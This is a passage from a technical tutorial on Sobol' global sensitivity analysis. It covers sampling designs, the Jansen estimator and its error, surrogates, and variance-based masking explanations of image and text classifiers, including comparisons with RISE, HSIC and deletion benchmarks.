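Suppose $f = X_1 + X_2 X_3$, one row of $A$ is $(1, 2, 3)$, and the same row of $B$ is $(0, -1, 1)$. The output for $A$ is 7. The three hybrid rows are $(0, 2, 3)$, $(1, -1, 3)$ and $(1, 2, 1)$, with outputs 6, $-2$ and 3, so the changes are 1, 9 and 4. Half their squares are 0.5, 40.5 and 8. The expected value is 1 for every input, so the estimate has to average over many rows.

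The same runs also yield first-order indices if the user evaluates $B$ as well. A row of $B$ and the same row of $A_B^{(i)}$ share only input $i$, so the more $X_i$ determines the output by itself, the closer the two outputs are:

$$\hat S_i = 1 - \frac{1}{2N\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(f)} \sum_{v=1}^{N} \left( f(B)_v - f(A_B^{(i)})_v \right)^2.$$

Statisticians call such schemes pick-freeze designs because each one freezes some inputs and picks new values for the rest. Costa, Gadat and colleagues (2026), in *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis*, point out that these designs require the output to have finite moments but don't require the function to be smooth. That suits neural networks, whose outputs often have kinks.

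### Four designs

Evaluating $A$, $B$ and the $d$ hybrid matrices takes $N(d+2)$ runs. A user who wants only total-effect indices can skip the runs on $B$. The remaining runs form the radial design, in which each of $N$ baseline points has $d$ neighbours that each differ from it in one input.

The winding stairs design needs slightly fewer model evaluations. It changes one input at a time in a repeating cycle, starting each change from the previous point, and compares each output with the one before. The naive design draws a fresh pair of points for every comparison.

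| Design | Evaluations | Indices |
|---|---|---|
| $A$, $B$ and hybrids | $N(d+2)$ | All $S_i$ and $T_i$ |
| Radial | $N(d+1)$ | All $T_i$ |
| Winding stairs | $Nd+1$ | All $T_i$ |
| Naive | $2Nd$ | All $T_i$ |

All four evaluation counts are proportional to $d$. Estimating a separate index for every subset of inputs would take about $2^d N$ evaluations, according to Costa and colleagues. Their alternative updates all the subset indices after each random pair of runs, but it still has to store $2^d$ numbers.

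The naive design looks wasteful, but it can be the best choice for estimating a sum of indices, such as the mean dimension. In the radial design, each baseline output enters $d$ comparisons. If that output happens to be extreme, all $d$ squared changes tend to be large together, so the errors in the estimated indices are usually positively correlated. The effect of this correlation depends on what the user does with the estimates:

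$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat T_i \pm \hat T_j) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat T_i) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat T_j) \pm 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat T_i, \hat T_j).$$

A positive covariance makes a sum less accurate and a difference more accurate, and ranking two inputs depends on the difference.

In the running example with normally distributed inputs and a known output variance, $\hat T_2$ and $\hat T_3$ each have variance $2/N$. Their covariance is $0.75/N$ in the radial design and zero in the naive one. The radial design therefore lowers the variance of their difference from $4/N$ to $2.5/N$, but raises the variance of the sum of all three estimated indices from $4.5/N$ to $6/N$. It needs $4N$ evaluations instead of $6N$. For a fixed budget of evaluations, it therefore cuts the variance of the difference by more than half, but the variance of the sum by only about 11%.

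With more inputs, the naive design can become more efficient than the radial one, because the variance of a sum of $d$ indices includes $d(d-1)/2$ covariances. Hoyt and Owen compared the designs on their digit-reading network with $N = 100{,}000$. For the sum of the 784 indices, the radial design always had a higher variance than the naive one. For the raw class scores, the variance was always less than twice as high, so the radial design was still more efficient per evaluation. For some of the class probabilities, the naive design was more efficient. It can be much more efficient for products of many factors.

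Winding stairs had a lower variance than the radial design in every comparison. Hoyt and Owen used a version that starts a new chain after each pass through the inputs, which requires $N(d+1)$ evaluations. Each output in a chain is compared with at most two others, so one extreme value distorts the estimates less.

### Sampling error

Let $D$ be the change in output when only input $i$ is redrawn. The Jansen estimator averages $N$ independent values of $D^2$ and divides by $2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)$. If we ignore the error in the denominator, its variance is

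$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat T_i) \approx \frac{E[D^4] - E[D^2]^2}{4N\,\mathrm{Var}(f)^2}.$$

Dividing by $T_i^2 = E[D^2]^2 / (4\,\mathrm{Var}(f)^2)$ and taking the square root gives the relative error:

$$\frac{\text{standard error of } \hat T_i}{T_i} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{E[D^4]}{E[D^2]^2} - 1\right)}.$$

If $D$ is normally distributed with mean zero, then $E[D^4] = 3E[D^2]^2$, and the relative error is $\sqrt{2/N}$. That is 25% at $N = 32$ and 14% at $N = 100$. Halving the error takes four times as many evaluations. The relative error does not depend on the size of the index, so an input with an index of 0.001 needs no more rows than one with an index of 0.5 for the same relative error.

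The average is less accurate when the changes have heavier tails. In the running example, redrawing $X_1$ gives a normally distributed change, but redrawing $X_2$ gives a change multiplied by $X_3$, which is sometimes near zero and sometimes large. The relative error for $X_2$ is $\sqrt{8/N}$, or 50% at $N = 32$. Estimates are even less reliable for rare effects. If redrawing an input changes the output in only 1% of cases, an estimate from 32 rows will miss the effect completely more than 70% of the time.

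The estimated variance in the denominator also has an error, of about 25% with 32 independent outputs from a normal distribution. This error multiplies every index by the same factor, so it can distort their sizes but not their order.

### Three worked costs

Suppose a user divides an image into an 11 by 11 grid and wants an index for each of the 121 regions. With $N = 32$, the radial design takes $32 \times 122 = 3{,}904$ evaluations. The table compares this case with the 784 pixels of the digit network at $N = 100{,}000$ and with a prompt of 10,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) at $N = 100$. The last row assumes normally distributed changes.

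| | 121 regions, $N = 32$ | 784 pixels, $N = 100{,}000$ | 10,000 tokens, $N = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N(d+2)$ | 3,936 | 78,600,000 | 1,000,200 |
| $N(d+1)$ | 3,904 | 78,500,000 | 1,000,100 |
| $Nd+1$ | 3,873 | 78,400,001 | 1,000,001 |
| $2Nd$ | 7,744 | 156,800,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Relative error | 25% | 0.4% | 14% |

At 1,000 images per second, the 3,904 evaluations take about four seconds and the 78.5 million take almost 22 hours. Few users would need that many evaluations. Hoyt and Owen chose such a large $N$ to compare the variances of the designs, and $N = 100$ would require only 78,500 evaluations.

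The prompt is expensive because each of the million evaluations processes 10,000 tokens, or about 10 billion tokens in total. At one dollar per million tokens, explaining one output would cost about \$10,000.

Scoring groups of inputs instead of individual inputs lowers the cost. *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* (2025) does this with pick-freeze estimators that redraw a whole group at once. Splitting the prompt into 100 passages reduces the radial design to 10,100 evaluations, or about \$100. A group's index is at least as large as that of any input in it, so if a passage's index is near zero, the user can discard every token in it. A high index doesn't show which tokens in the passage matter, but the user can split the passage and run the method again.

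### Which estimator to use

The Jansen formula is one of many estimators of the total-effect index, and for a long time it was hard to choose among them because each comparison used its own test functions and sample sizes. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, compared eight estimators while randomly varying the number of inputs (3 to 100), the total number of runs (10 to 1,000), the input distribution, the sampling method and the measure of success.

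Puy and colleagues also randomized the test functions. They assigned each input one of ten simple curves, such as a cubic, a sine wave or a step, then included 30–50% of the possible pairwise products and 10–30% of the three-way products. The weights made a few effects much larger than the rest. The design required 18,432 simulations.

Four estimators ranked the inputs well: Jansen's, one by Janon and Monod, one by Razavi and Gupta, and one by Azzini and Rosati. The median correlation between estimated and true ranks was about 0.9 for these four and between about 0.2 and 0.35 for the other four. Jansen's estimator reached about 0.9 with 2 to 20 runs per input and ranked the inputs almost perfectly with 40 to 60. It was also among the three best at estimating the index values. Razavi and Gupta's estimator was not, because it tended to overestimate every index, which doesn't change the ranking.

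Some of the weaker estimators produced negative indices or errors above 100, although a true index always lies between 0 and 1. Homma and Saltelli's 1996 formula shows how this can happen. It in effect replaces half the mean of $D^2$ with the mean of $f(A)_v$ times the change in output. This product has the same expected value, but it can be negative, and its noise depends on the size of the whole output. For an input with $T_i = 0.01$ in a linear model with normally distributed inputs and a mean output of zero, the relative error at $N = 100$ is 14% for Jansen's formula and about 140% for Homma and Saltelli's, which gives a negative index about a quarter of the time.

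Puy and colleagues then applied Sobol' indices to their own benchmark to find out what drove the errors. For ranking, the largest single influence was the measure of success, and all the estimators did better when only the order of the most important inputs counted. The input distribution explained about 10–20% of the variance in the performance of the four best estimators, which did noticeably worse on skewed distributions. Much of the remaining variation came from interactions between the test conditions, so a comparison that changes one condition at a time can be misleading.

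The share of active interactions did not affect any estimator's performance. However, the test functions had no interactions above third order, so this result may not hold for networks. Puy and colleagues also computed the "true" indices with Jansen's estimator on a larger sample. This may have favoured that estimator slightly, but not enough to explain the gap between the two groups of estimators.

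Jansen's estimator remains a common choice. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) uses it because it is numerically stable and has low variance, particularly in strongly nonlinear models. But no estimator is best for indices of every size. In the tests of *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026), one estimator did best on large indices but poorly on small ones, while another did best on small indices but was less accurate on large ones.

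### Quasi-random sampling

Independent random points form clusters and leave gaps. Quasi-random sequences, the best known of which Sobol' also devised, place each new point so that the whole set covers the input space more evenly. To build $A$ and $B$, the user generates $N$ points in $2d$ dimensions and takes the first $d$ columns as $A$ and the last $d$ as $B$.

According to Iooss and Lemaître, estimating one index to within 10% can take 10,000 random evaluations in practice, though quasi-random points sometimes reduce this by a factor of ten. For normally distributed changes, $\sqrt{2/N}$ implies that only 200 rows are needed, so the number depends heavily on the estimator and the model. In the benchmark, seven of the eight estimators were more accurate with quasi-random points.

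The gain from quasi-random points is less certain for a network with many inputs. Puy and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that ordinary random points may give more accurate estimates when high-order interactions matter. Quasi-random points are also not independent, so the error formula above doesn't apply to them. Users can instead gauge the error by randomizing the sequence several times and measuring how much the estimates vary.

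### Polynomial surrogates

If the model is slow to run, a user can fit a fast approximation to a few hundred runs and compute the indices from the approximation. Iooss and Lemaître fitted a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model, to 100 runs of their flood model with its five remaining inputs, then ran the Gaussian process 70 million times. It gave a total-effect index of 45.5% for the river's flow rate, compared with 48.2% from the original model, and all five indices were within 17% of the original values.

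Polynomial surrogates do not even need the second round of sampling. The method, known as polynomial chaos expansion, writes the function as a weighted sum of polynomials:

$$f(X) \approx \sum_{\alpha} w_\alpha \Phi_\alpha(X).$$

The label $\alpha = (\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_d)$ lists the degree of the polynomial in each input. The polynomials suit the input distribution in such a way that each has a mean square of 1 and any two are uncorrelated. The variance of the surrogate is then the sum of the squared weights, leaving out the constant term, and a polynomial involves input $i$ exactly when $\alpha_i > 0$. Hence

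$$T_i = \frac{\sum_{\alpha:\, \alpha_i > 0} w_\alpha^2}{\sum_{\alpha \neq 0} w_\alpha^2}.$$

For the running example with normal inputs, only the weights for $X_1$ and $X_2 X_3$ are nonzero. Both equal 1, so $T_1 = T_2 = T_3 = 1/2$ with no sampling error. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) calls this type of surrogate perhaps the best-known one whose indices follow directly from the fit.

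Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos*, applied the method to a network that classifies defects in photographs of welds. They scored the brightness, rotation and tilt of one image rather than its pixels, running the network on 1,000 combinations of the three. With three inputs and polynomials up to degree four, they had only 35 weights to fit, and the surrogate had a relative error of 0.057. Adding up their indices for single inputs and interactions gives total effects of 0.69 for tilt, 0.42 for brightness and 0.30 for rotation.

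Bahr and colleagues ran a second test on a network that checks brand emblems in BMW's car factories. They took 100 photographs, physically varying the brightness of the lighting and the angle of rotation. The interaction between the two inputs accounted for 40% of the variance, more than either input alone.

Polynomial chaos expansion is hard to extend to many inputs because it needs $(K+d)!/(K!\,d!)$ polynomials to cover degrees up to $K$ in $d$ inputs. For degree four, this is 35 with three inputs, 9.7 million with 121 image regions and about 16 billion with 784 pixels. *Deep Polynomial Chaos Expansion* (Exenberger, Ranftl and Peharz, 2025) avoids listing them all. Its model divides the inputs into small groups, fits polynomials within each group, and combines the results through layers of products and weighted sums. Each product multiplies functions of separate groups, so averages can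 be computed group by group and the model's indices are still exact. The model handles thousands of inputs, and in the paper's tests it predicted about as well as an ordinary neural network.

Exact indices of a surrogate are not exact indices of the original network, however. Panin (2019), in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, derived bounds on the resulting error. With $n$ noise-free runs and a surrogate made of sine and cosine terms, the expected squared error of an index falls at least as fast as

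$$\left(\frac{n}{\ln n}\right)^{-2p/d},$$

where $p$ measures the function's smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives it has. With random sampling, the squared error falls as $1/n$ regardless of smoothness. The bound therefore guarantees a faster rate than sampling only if $p$ is greater than $d/2$. Two derivatives are enough for three inputs, but 784 pixels would require more than 392. A function that depends mainly on a few inputs can do much better than this worst case. Even so, the result favours surrogates for a handful of smooth inputs and direct sampling for pixels, especially as smooth surrogates fit jumps badly.

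### Using an existing sample

Given-data methods estimate indices from an existing sample of inputs and outputs, so they can be used when the model cannot be run on new inputs. This is straightforward for first-order indices, because the user can divide the sample into bins by the value of $X_i$, like the slices of the scatterplot described earlier. The same $N$ runs are used for all $d$ inputs, so the number of evaluations does not have to be multiplied by $d$.

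Total-effect indices are much harder to estimate, because they require pairs of cases that agree on every input except one. A random sample contains almost no such pairs. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) describes a method that instead compares nearest neighbours, which are cases whose other inputs are as close as possible. This works well in low dimensions. But with ten uniformly distributed inputs and 10,000 cases, a box must span 36% of the range of each of the nine other inputs to contain one case on average. With 784 inputs it must span almost 99%, so the neighbours are hardly closer than two random cases. According to *Sensitivity analysis from a single input/output sample* (2023), nearest-neighbour estimates of total-effect indices cannot achieve the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ decline in error with five or more inputs.

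*Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* estimates first-order indices in the same situation. Its inputs are the weights of analog neural networks, each of which is slightly wrong after programming. Users cannot choose these errors in either the hardware or its simulator, so the researchers could not build the hybrid matrices. They could only program the network repeatedly and record the random weights and the resulting performance.

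One of their networks finds bright spots in small satellite images and has 10,696 weights. The other sorts photographs into ten classes and has 174,128. Storing 10,000 samples for the larger network takes about 13 gigabytes, and they used 750,000. Their algorithm therefore reads the samples in batches and keeps only running totals for 50 bins per weight.

Small estimation errors add up when there are many inputs. On a test function with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 samples, the positive estimates of the first-order indices summed to 4.37, although the true indices summed to 0.35. A true index is never negative, so the spread of the negative estimates indicates the size of the noise. Only estimates more than four times that size were kept as real effects.

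| | Satellite network | Photograph classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10,696 | 174,128 |
| Samples | 50,000 | 750,000 |
| Output studied | Average predicted brightness of the spot | Share of 1,000 test images classified correctly |
| Weights kept | 209 | 1,205 |
| Sum of their indices | 0.96 | 0.28 |

The satellite figure is imprecise. With a threshold of three times the noise instead of four, the first-order indices add up to 1.14, which is impossible because their sum cannot exceed 1. For the classifier, programming errors lowered the average accuracy from 88.9% to about 68%. Of the 1,205 selected weights, 768 were in a single layer near the input.

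The study estimates only first-order indices because pick-freeze sampling is impossible on this hardware and given-data estimates of total effects need far more samples. This is a serious limitation for the classifier, where the selected weights explain only 28% of the variance and the method cannot separate the rest into interactions and small individual effects below the threshold. In an ordinary digital network, the user can set every weight, pixel or word at will, so the only obstacle to estimating total effects is the amount of computation. For 174,128 weights and $N = 100$, the radial design would take about 17.4 million evaluations, each requiring a pass through all 1,000 test images.

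## Explaining one prediction by random masking

To find out why a network labelled a photograph "lynx", a user needs variations of that photograph. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) produced these by hiding parts of the image at random, and computed a total-effect index for each part. The method uses only the network's outputs, so it also works on networks that companies offer online without revealing the weights.

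### From photograph to heatmap

The user first divides the image into an 11 by 11 grid. A mask gives each of the 121 regions a number between 0 and 1, which says how much of the region to keep. The rest is the pick-freeze scheme from the previous section, with mask values as the inputs:

1. Draw two sets of $N = 32$ masks, $A$ and $B$, from a quasi-random sequence that imitates independent, uniform values, and form the 121 hybrid sets.
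2. Stretch every mask to the size of the image and use it to blend the image with a baseline colour.
3. Run the network on each blended image and record its score for the class of interest.
4. Turn the scores into 121 total-effect indices with the Jansen estimator.
5. Stretch the grid of indices smoothly to the size of the image and display it as a heatmap.

In step 2, a pixel with value $x$ in a region with mask value $m$ becomes

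$$m x + (1 - m)\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the baseline. With a black baseline ($\mu = 0$) and $m = 0.25$, a pixel of brightness 0.8 drops to 0.2.

The procedure takes 3,936 model evaluations, including the runs on $B$ for first-order indices. Comparing first-order and total-effect indices can reveal interactions between image regions. In one photograph of a lynx, the tips of the ears mattered mainly when an eye was also visible, so they stood out more in the total-effect map than in the first-order map.

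DEEL's *Sobol Attribution Method*, a documentation page for the Xplique software, gives a default of an 8 by 8 grid and $N = 32$, or 2,112 evaluations. It recommends grids of 7 to 11 cells a side and calls values of $N$ above 64 useless. With $N = 32$, each index has a sampling error of roughly 25%. The advice is reasonable for someone who only wants to see which part of the image stands out, but this error is too large for comparing two similar regions.

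### What the index now measures

Masking avoids the problem of dependent inputs by treating the mask values, rather than the pixels, as the inputs. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, but the user draws the mask values independently, so the ANOVA decomposition holds exactly. It decomposes the variance of the class score over masked copies of one image. Each index therefore applies only to that image, and it depends on the baseline, the grid and the distribution of the masks.

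A linear model shows the effect of the baseline. Suppose the output is $\sum_i w_i x_i$, with one pixel per region. After masking, region $i$ contributes $w_i(\mu + M_i(x_i - \mu))$, where $M_i$ is its random mask value. The contributions are independent and all the $M_i$ have the same variance, so

$$T_i = \frac{w_i^2 (x_i - \mu)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2 (x_j - \mu)^2}.$$

A region that already has the baseline colour gets an index of zero, however large its weight. For a model that simply adds up the brightness of two regions, one dark and one light, the baseline determines the ranking:

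| Baseline | Dark region (0.1) | Light region (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| White (1) | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A black cat on a black baseline can therefore look unimportant to the network even if the network relies on it. Grey is not neutral either. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (*Back to the Baseline*, 2025) fed networks images containing only the baseline, and for most of the baselines they tried, the networks still confidently predicted a class. Xplique can also blur regions instead of fading them to a colour. Blurring preserves a region's average colour, so the index measures how much the prediction depends on fine detail.

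The choice of grid matters because each index is computed for a whole cell. Suppose a dog covers four cells and adds 1 to the class score in each, while a ball covers one cell and adds 2. If the score is additive, each index is proportional to the square of the cell's contribution, so the ball gets 0.5 and each dog cell gets 0.125. On a coarser grid with the whole dog in one cell, the dog gets $16/20 = 0.8$ and the ball gets 0.2. The brightest spot on the heatmap moves from the ball to the dog, although the network and the photograph are the same.

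The mask distribution affects how much interaction the user finds, so a reader needs to know it to interpret a heatmap properly. Suppose the network needs to see both of two regions, so the class score is the product of their mask values. If the mask values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the interaction accounts for 14% of the variance and each region has a total-effect index of 0.57. If each region is fully visible or fully hidden with equal probability, the interaction accounts for 33% and the indices rise to 0.67. If each region is fully visible 95% of the time and fully hidden otherwise, the interaction falls to 3%.

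### The 2021 image results

Fel and colleagues compared their method mainly with RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation), a masking method from 2018. RISE generates random masks that each hide about half of the regions, then averages the masks, weighting each by the class score it produced. They ran RISE with 8,000 evaluations, about twice as many as their own method used. They also tested white-box methods, which are usually much faster but need access to the network's gradients or internal activations.

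The first test, the pointing game, checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. The table gives the success rate, in percent, for a ResNet50 on two photograph collections, Pascal VOC and COCO. Grad-CAM and cMWP are white-box methods.

| Method | VOC | VOC, difficult images | COCO | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 69.6 | 42.4 | 27.8 | – |
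| RISE | 86.4 | 78.8 | 54.7 | 13.2 |
| Sobol' | 89.6 | 80.2 | 57.3 | 6.4 |
| Signed Sobol' | 86.7 | 73.0 | 57.5 | 6.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.4 | 82.3 | 57.3 | 0.015 |
| cMWP | 90.7 | 82.1 | 58.5 | 0.040 |

The Sobol' method beat RISE on both VOC and COCO in half the time, and came within about a point of the best white-box method. Always pointing at the centre of the image succeeds 70% of the time on VOC, so the difficult images and COCO are more informative. These figures give a user with access to the network's internals little reason to use masking, which takes over a hundred times as long.

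The second test, deletion, replaces pixels with grey, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and averages the class score as it does so. A low average means that the score fell early, so the prediction depended on highly ranked pixels. Fel and colleagues used four convolutional networks and 2,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Integrated Gradients, a white-box method, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. Occlusion hides one region at a time.

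| Method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| Occlusion | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| Sobol' | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| Signed Sobol' | 0.145 | 0.114 | 0.147 | 0.141 |

The Sobol' method was the best black-box method on all four networks. It beat Integrated Gradients only on ResNet50V2, by 0.002. On EfficientNet, even a random order scored 0.124, which leaves little room for any method to improve on that. Interactions seem to matter, since first-order indices from the same procedure scored 0.170 on ResNet50V2, much worse than the 0.121 for total effects.

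Fel and colleagues also measured how quickly the maps converge. For 500 images and a 7 by 7 grid, they compared each method's ranking of regions after a given number of evaluations with its own ranking after about 10,000. After 1,000 evaluations, the rank correlation was 0.8 for the Sobol' method and 0.65 for RISE. After 7,000, it was 0.97 for the Sobol' method and 0.73 for RISE. This tests stability, not correctness, because each method serves as its own reference. For example, a method that always ranked regions by their distance from the centre, whatever the image, would score 1.

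Stable rankings let a user save computation. With only 492 evaluations ($N = 4$), the deletion score on ResNet50V2 was 0.151, far better than for a random order. The indices are very inaccurate at that sample size, so the deletion test seems to require only a rough ordering.

### The signed variant

To give the total-effect index a direction, Fel and colleagues proposed multiplying it by the sign of the change when the user hides region $i$ alone:

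$$T_i^{\Delta} = T_i \times \mathrm{sign}\big(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})\big),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the original image with region $i$ replaced by the baseline. This takes one more evaluation per region, plus one for the original image.

The sign should help most when a photograph shows several kinds of object. If a picture shows a dog and a bicycle, hiding the bicycle may raise the score for "dog" considerably, and the unsigned map then highlights the bicycle. In the pointing game with the VGG16 network on VOC, adding the sign raised the success rate from 87.7% to 89.8%, and from 75.3% to 82.4% on difficult images. It helped slightly on COCO. But with ResNet50 on VOC, it lowered the rate from 89.6% to 86.7%.

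The sign also made every deletion score worse, and on EfficientNet and MobileNetV2 the signed maps did worse than a random order. Fel and colleagues point out that ImageNet photographs usually show a single object, so the region with the most variance generally belongs to the right class. That explains why the sign is unnecessary, but not why it worsens the scores. For a linear model with a zero baseline, the signed index would give the best possible deletion order, since it ranks pixels by $w_i x_i$.

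Redundancy is a likely cause. Suppose a network recognises a cat if either eye is visible, and the masks show or hide each eye with equal probability. Each eye then has a total-effect index of 2/3. Hiding one eye in the full image doesn't change the output, so that eye's sign and signed score are both zero. With a real network the change would be slightly positive or negative, more or less by accident, and an important region could drop to the bottom of the ranking. Occlusion also hides one region at a time, and its poor deletion scores fit this explanation.

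### Words instead of regions

A word can't be partly masked, so for text Fel and colleagues rounded the mask values, keeping a word if its value was above 0.5 and removing it otherwise. They tested the method on two networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative, one based on the language model BERT and the other on an older design called an LSTM. They removed up to 20 words from each of 1,000 sentences, starting with those ranked most important, and again a lower score was better.

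| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.689 | 0.538 |
| Sobol' | 0.662 | 0.523 |
| Signed Sobol' | 0.598 | 0.461 |
| Occlusion (one word at a time) | 0.531 | 0.440 |

The simplest method performed best. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the masks, which remove half the words on average and so often destroy the other evidence for the prediction. When they kept about 95% of the words, the signed variant scored 0.527 on BERT, slightly better than occlusion.

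The formula for the index shows why this change closed the gap. If the user keeps each word with probability $p$, then for any fixed choice of the other words the output takes one of two values, $f_{+i}$ with word $i$ and $f_{-i}$ without it. Their variance is $p(1-p)$ times the squared difference, so

$$T_i = \frac{p(1-p)\,E\big[(f_{+i} - f_{-i})^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

The average runs over random selections of the other words. As $p$ approaches 1, nearly all of them are present, and the signed index ranks the words in the same order as occlusion. In a 20-word sentence, the other 19 words are all present 38% of the time if $p = 0.95$, but only about twice in a million if $p = 0.5$. So the method caught up with occlusion largely because it became nearly the same method, and the experiment gives no evidence that modelling interactions helped.

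Fel and colleagues suggest that classifying sentiment in film reviews may be too easy a task to need interactions. But deleting words also leaves ungrammatical text, which the network may handle oddly. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) avoid deletion by replacing one token at a time with others of similar meaning. Since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, they sample several answers before and after each replacement and compare the two distributions. Their method suits free-form answers better than a score for one class does, but changing one token at a time can miss effects that need two changes at once.

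### What pointing and deletion scores can establish

A total-effect index is correct by definition as a description of how the network responds to random masks, up to sampling error, so that description needs no benchmark. The benchmarks are meant to show that the index is also informative about how the network handled the original image, which is harder to verify.

The pointing game measures agreement with people. It checks one pixel per heatmap, and it counts a correct explanation as a failure if the network relies on the background. In a well-known example, a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, so an accurate heatmap would highlight the snow and fail. For the same reason, the test is of little use for judging explanations of a network's mistakes, which Fel and colleagues consider one of the main reasons to want explanations.

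Deletion measures the network's own behaviour, so it doesn't have this problem. A deletion score well below that of a random order shows that the ranking identifies pixels whose replacement lowers the class score. Deletion can't show that the sizes of the indices are right, because it uses only their order. It also favours masking methods, since they too replace parts of an image with a flat colour.

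A more damaging problem is that the ranking of methods depends on the baseline, the value that replaces deleted pixels. When Picard, Fel, Cadène and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images, the ranking changed greatly with the baseline. They show that this happens even for linear models. If the baseline is zero, the best order for deleting pixels depends on each pixel's weight times its value, but if the test adds random noise to the pixels, only the weights matter. A lead of 0.002 with grey replacement is therefore very weak evidence that one method is better.

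Insertion is the reverse of deletion. It starts from a baseline image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher score is better. Picard and colleagues found its rankings more stable than deletion's, but about 80% of the score came from images very unlike the training data. Fel and colleagues had already preferred deletion for a similar reason, and reported insertion only in their supplement. The objection is sound, but their method also did much worse than RISE on insertion, scoring 0.370 against about 0.55 on ResNet50.

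### Measuring dependence instead of variance

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, kept the masks but replaced the Sobol' index with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly two random quantities depend on each other. They used a 7 by 7 grid and binary masks that show each region with probability one half. In this case the criterion compares the outputs when region $i$ is visible with the outputs when it is hidden:

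$$\mathrm{HSIC}_i = \tfrac{1}{8}\Big(E[\ell(y_1, y_1')] + E[\ell(y_0, y_0')] - 2E[\ell(y_1, y_0)]\Big).$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_1'$ are outputs from two independent masks that show the region, and $y_0$ and $y_0'$ are outputs from two that hide it. The similarity $\ell$ is close to 1 for nearly equal outputs and close to 0 for distant ones. The result is zero if hiding the region leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged.

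If we replace $\ell$ with the product of the two outputs, the formula becomes one eighth of the squared difference between the average outputs, which is proportional to the first-order index. The HSIC score is therefore best understood as a more sensitive first-order index, because it can also detect that hiding a region makes the output more variable when the average stays the same.

Its main advantage is that it needs less computation, because the same runs are used for every region, as in given-data estimates of first-order indices. Novello and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images with 764 and 1,536 evaluations per image. These are their results for ResNet50. The last column, µFidelity, is the correlation between the importance of random sets of pixels and the drop in score when the test hides them.

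| Method | Seconds | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | µFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 8.4 | 0.114 | 0.554 | 0.182 |
| Sobol' | 5.3 | 0.121 | 0.370 | 0.230 |
| HSIC, 764 evaluations | 1.0 | 0.106 | 0.470 | 0.202 |
| HSIC, 1,536 evaluations | 1.7 | 0.105 | 0.481 | 0.187 |

HSIC had better deletion and insertion scores than the Sobol' method and was three to five times as fast. The µFidelity scores have error margins of about 0.034, too large to rank the methods clearly. Part of the speed advantage may come from HSIC's coarser grid. With 7 by 7 regions and $N = 32$, the Sobol' method would need 1,632 evaluations, about as many as the slower version of HSIC. But HSIC rankings also stabilized faster when all the methods used the same grid.

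RISE beat the Sobol' method on deletion for two of the four networks in this comparison, after losing on all four in 2021. The two papers report the same Sobol' deletion scores to three decimals, but different ones for RISE and Integrated Gradients. The later table may therefore combine results from two set-ups, so small differences in it deserve little weight. Novello and colleagues attribute RISE's strong insertion scores to its more spread-out heatmaps, which help when the test builds up an image from nothing, while sharper maps do better on deletion.

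HSIC is efficient, but it can miss regions that affect the output only in combination with others. Novello and colleagues give an example that, in terms of masks, has an output of 1 if region 1 is visible and exactly one of regions 2 and 3 is visible, and 0 otherwise. The output has the same distribution whether or not region 2 is visible, so region 2's HSIC score is zero. Its total-effect index is 2/3, the same as for the other two regions.

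A user can recover such effects by computing the score for a pair of regions and subtracting the two individual scores. Novello and colleagues prove that this isolates the interaction if the similarity measure for the masks has a suitable form. The calculation requires no new evaluations of the network, even for all 1,176 pairs on a 7 by 7 grid. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the most important single region, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. However, Novello and colleagues chose their example images by hand and say that not every image has significant interactions. A total-effect index would show that each whisker region matters but not which region it interacts with.

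### Changing the whole image

Bahr and colleagues, whose polynomial surrogates appeared in the previous section, varied the brightness, rotation and tilt of an entire photograph of a weld instead of fading out regions of it. These inputs are also independent by construction, and they need no baseline colour. A factory can use the resulting indices to see which disturbances affect the classifier, but not which part of the weld the classifier relies on.

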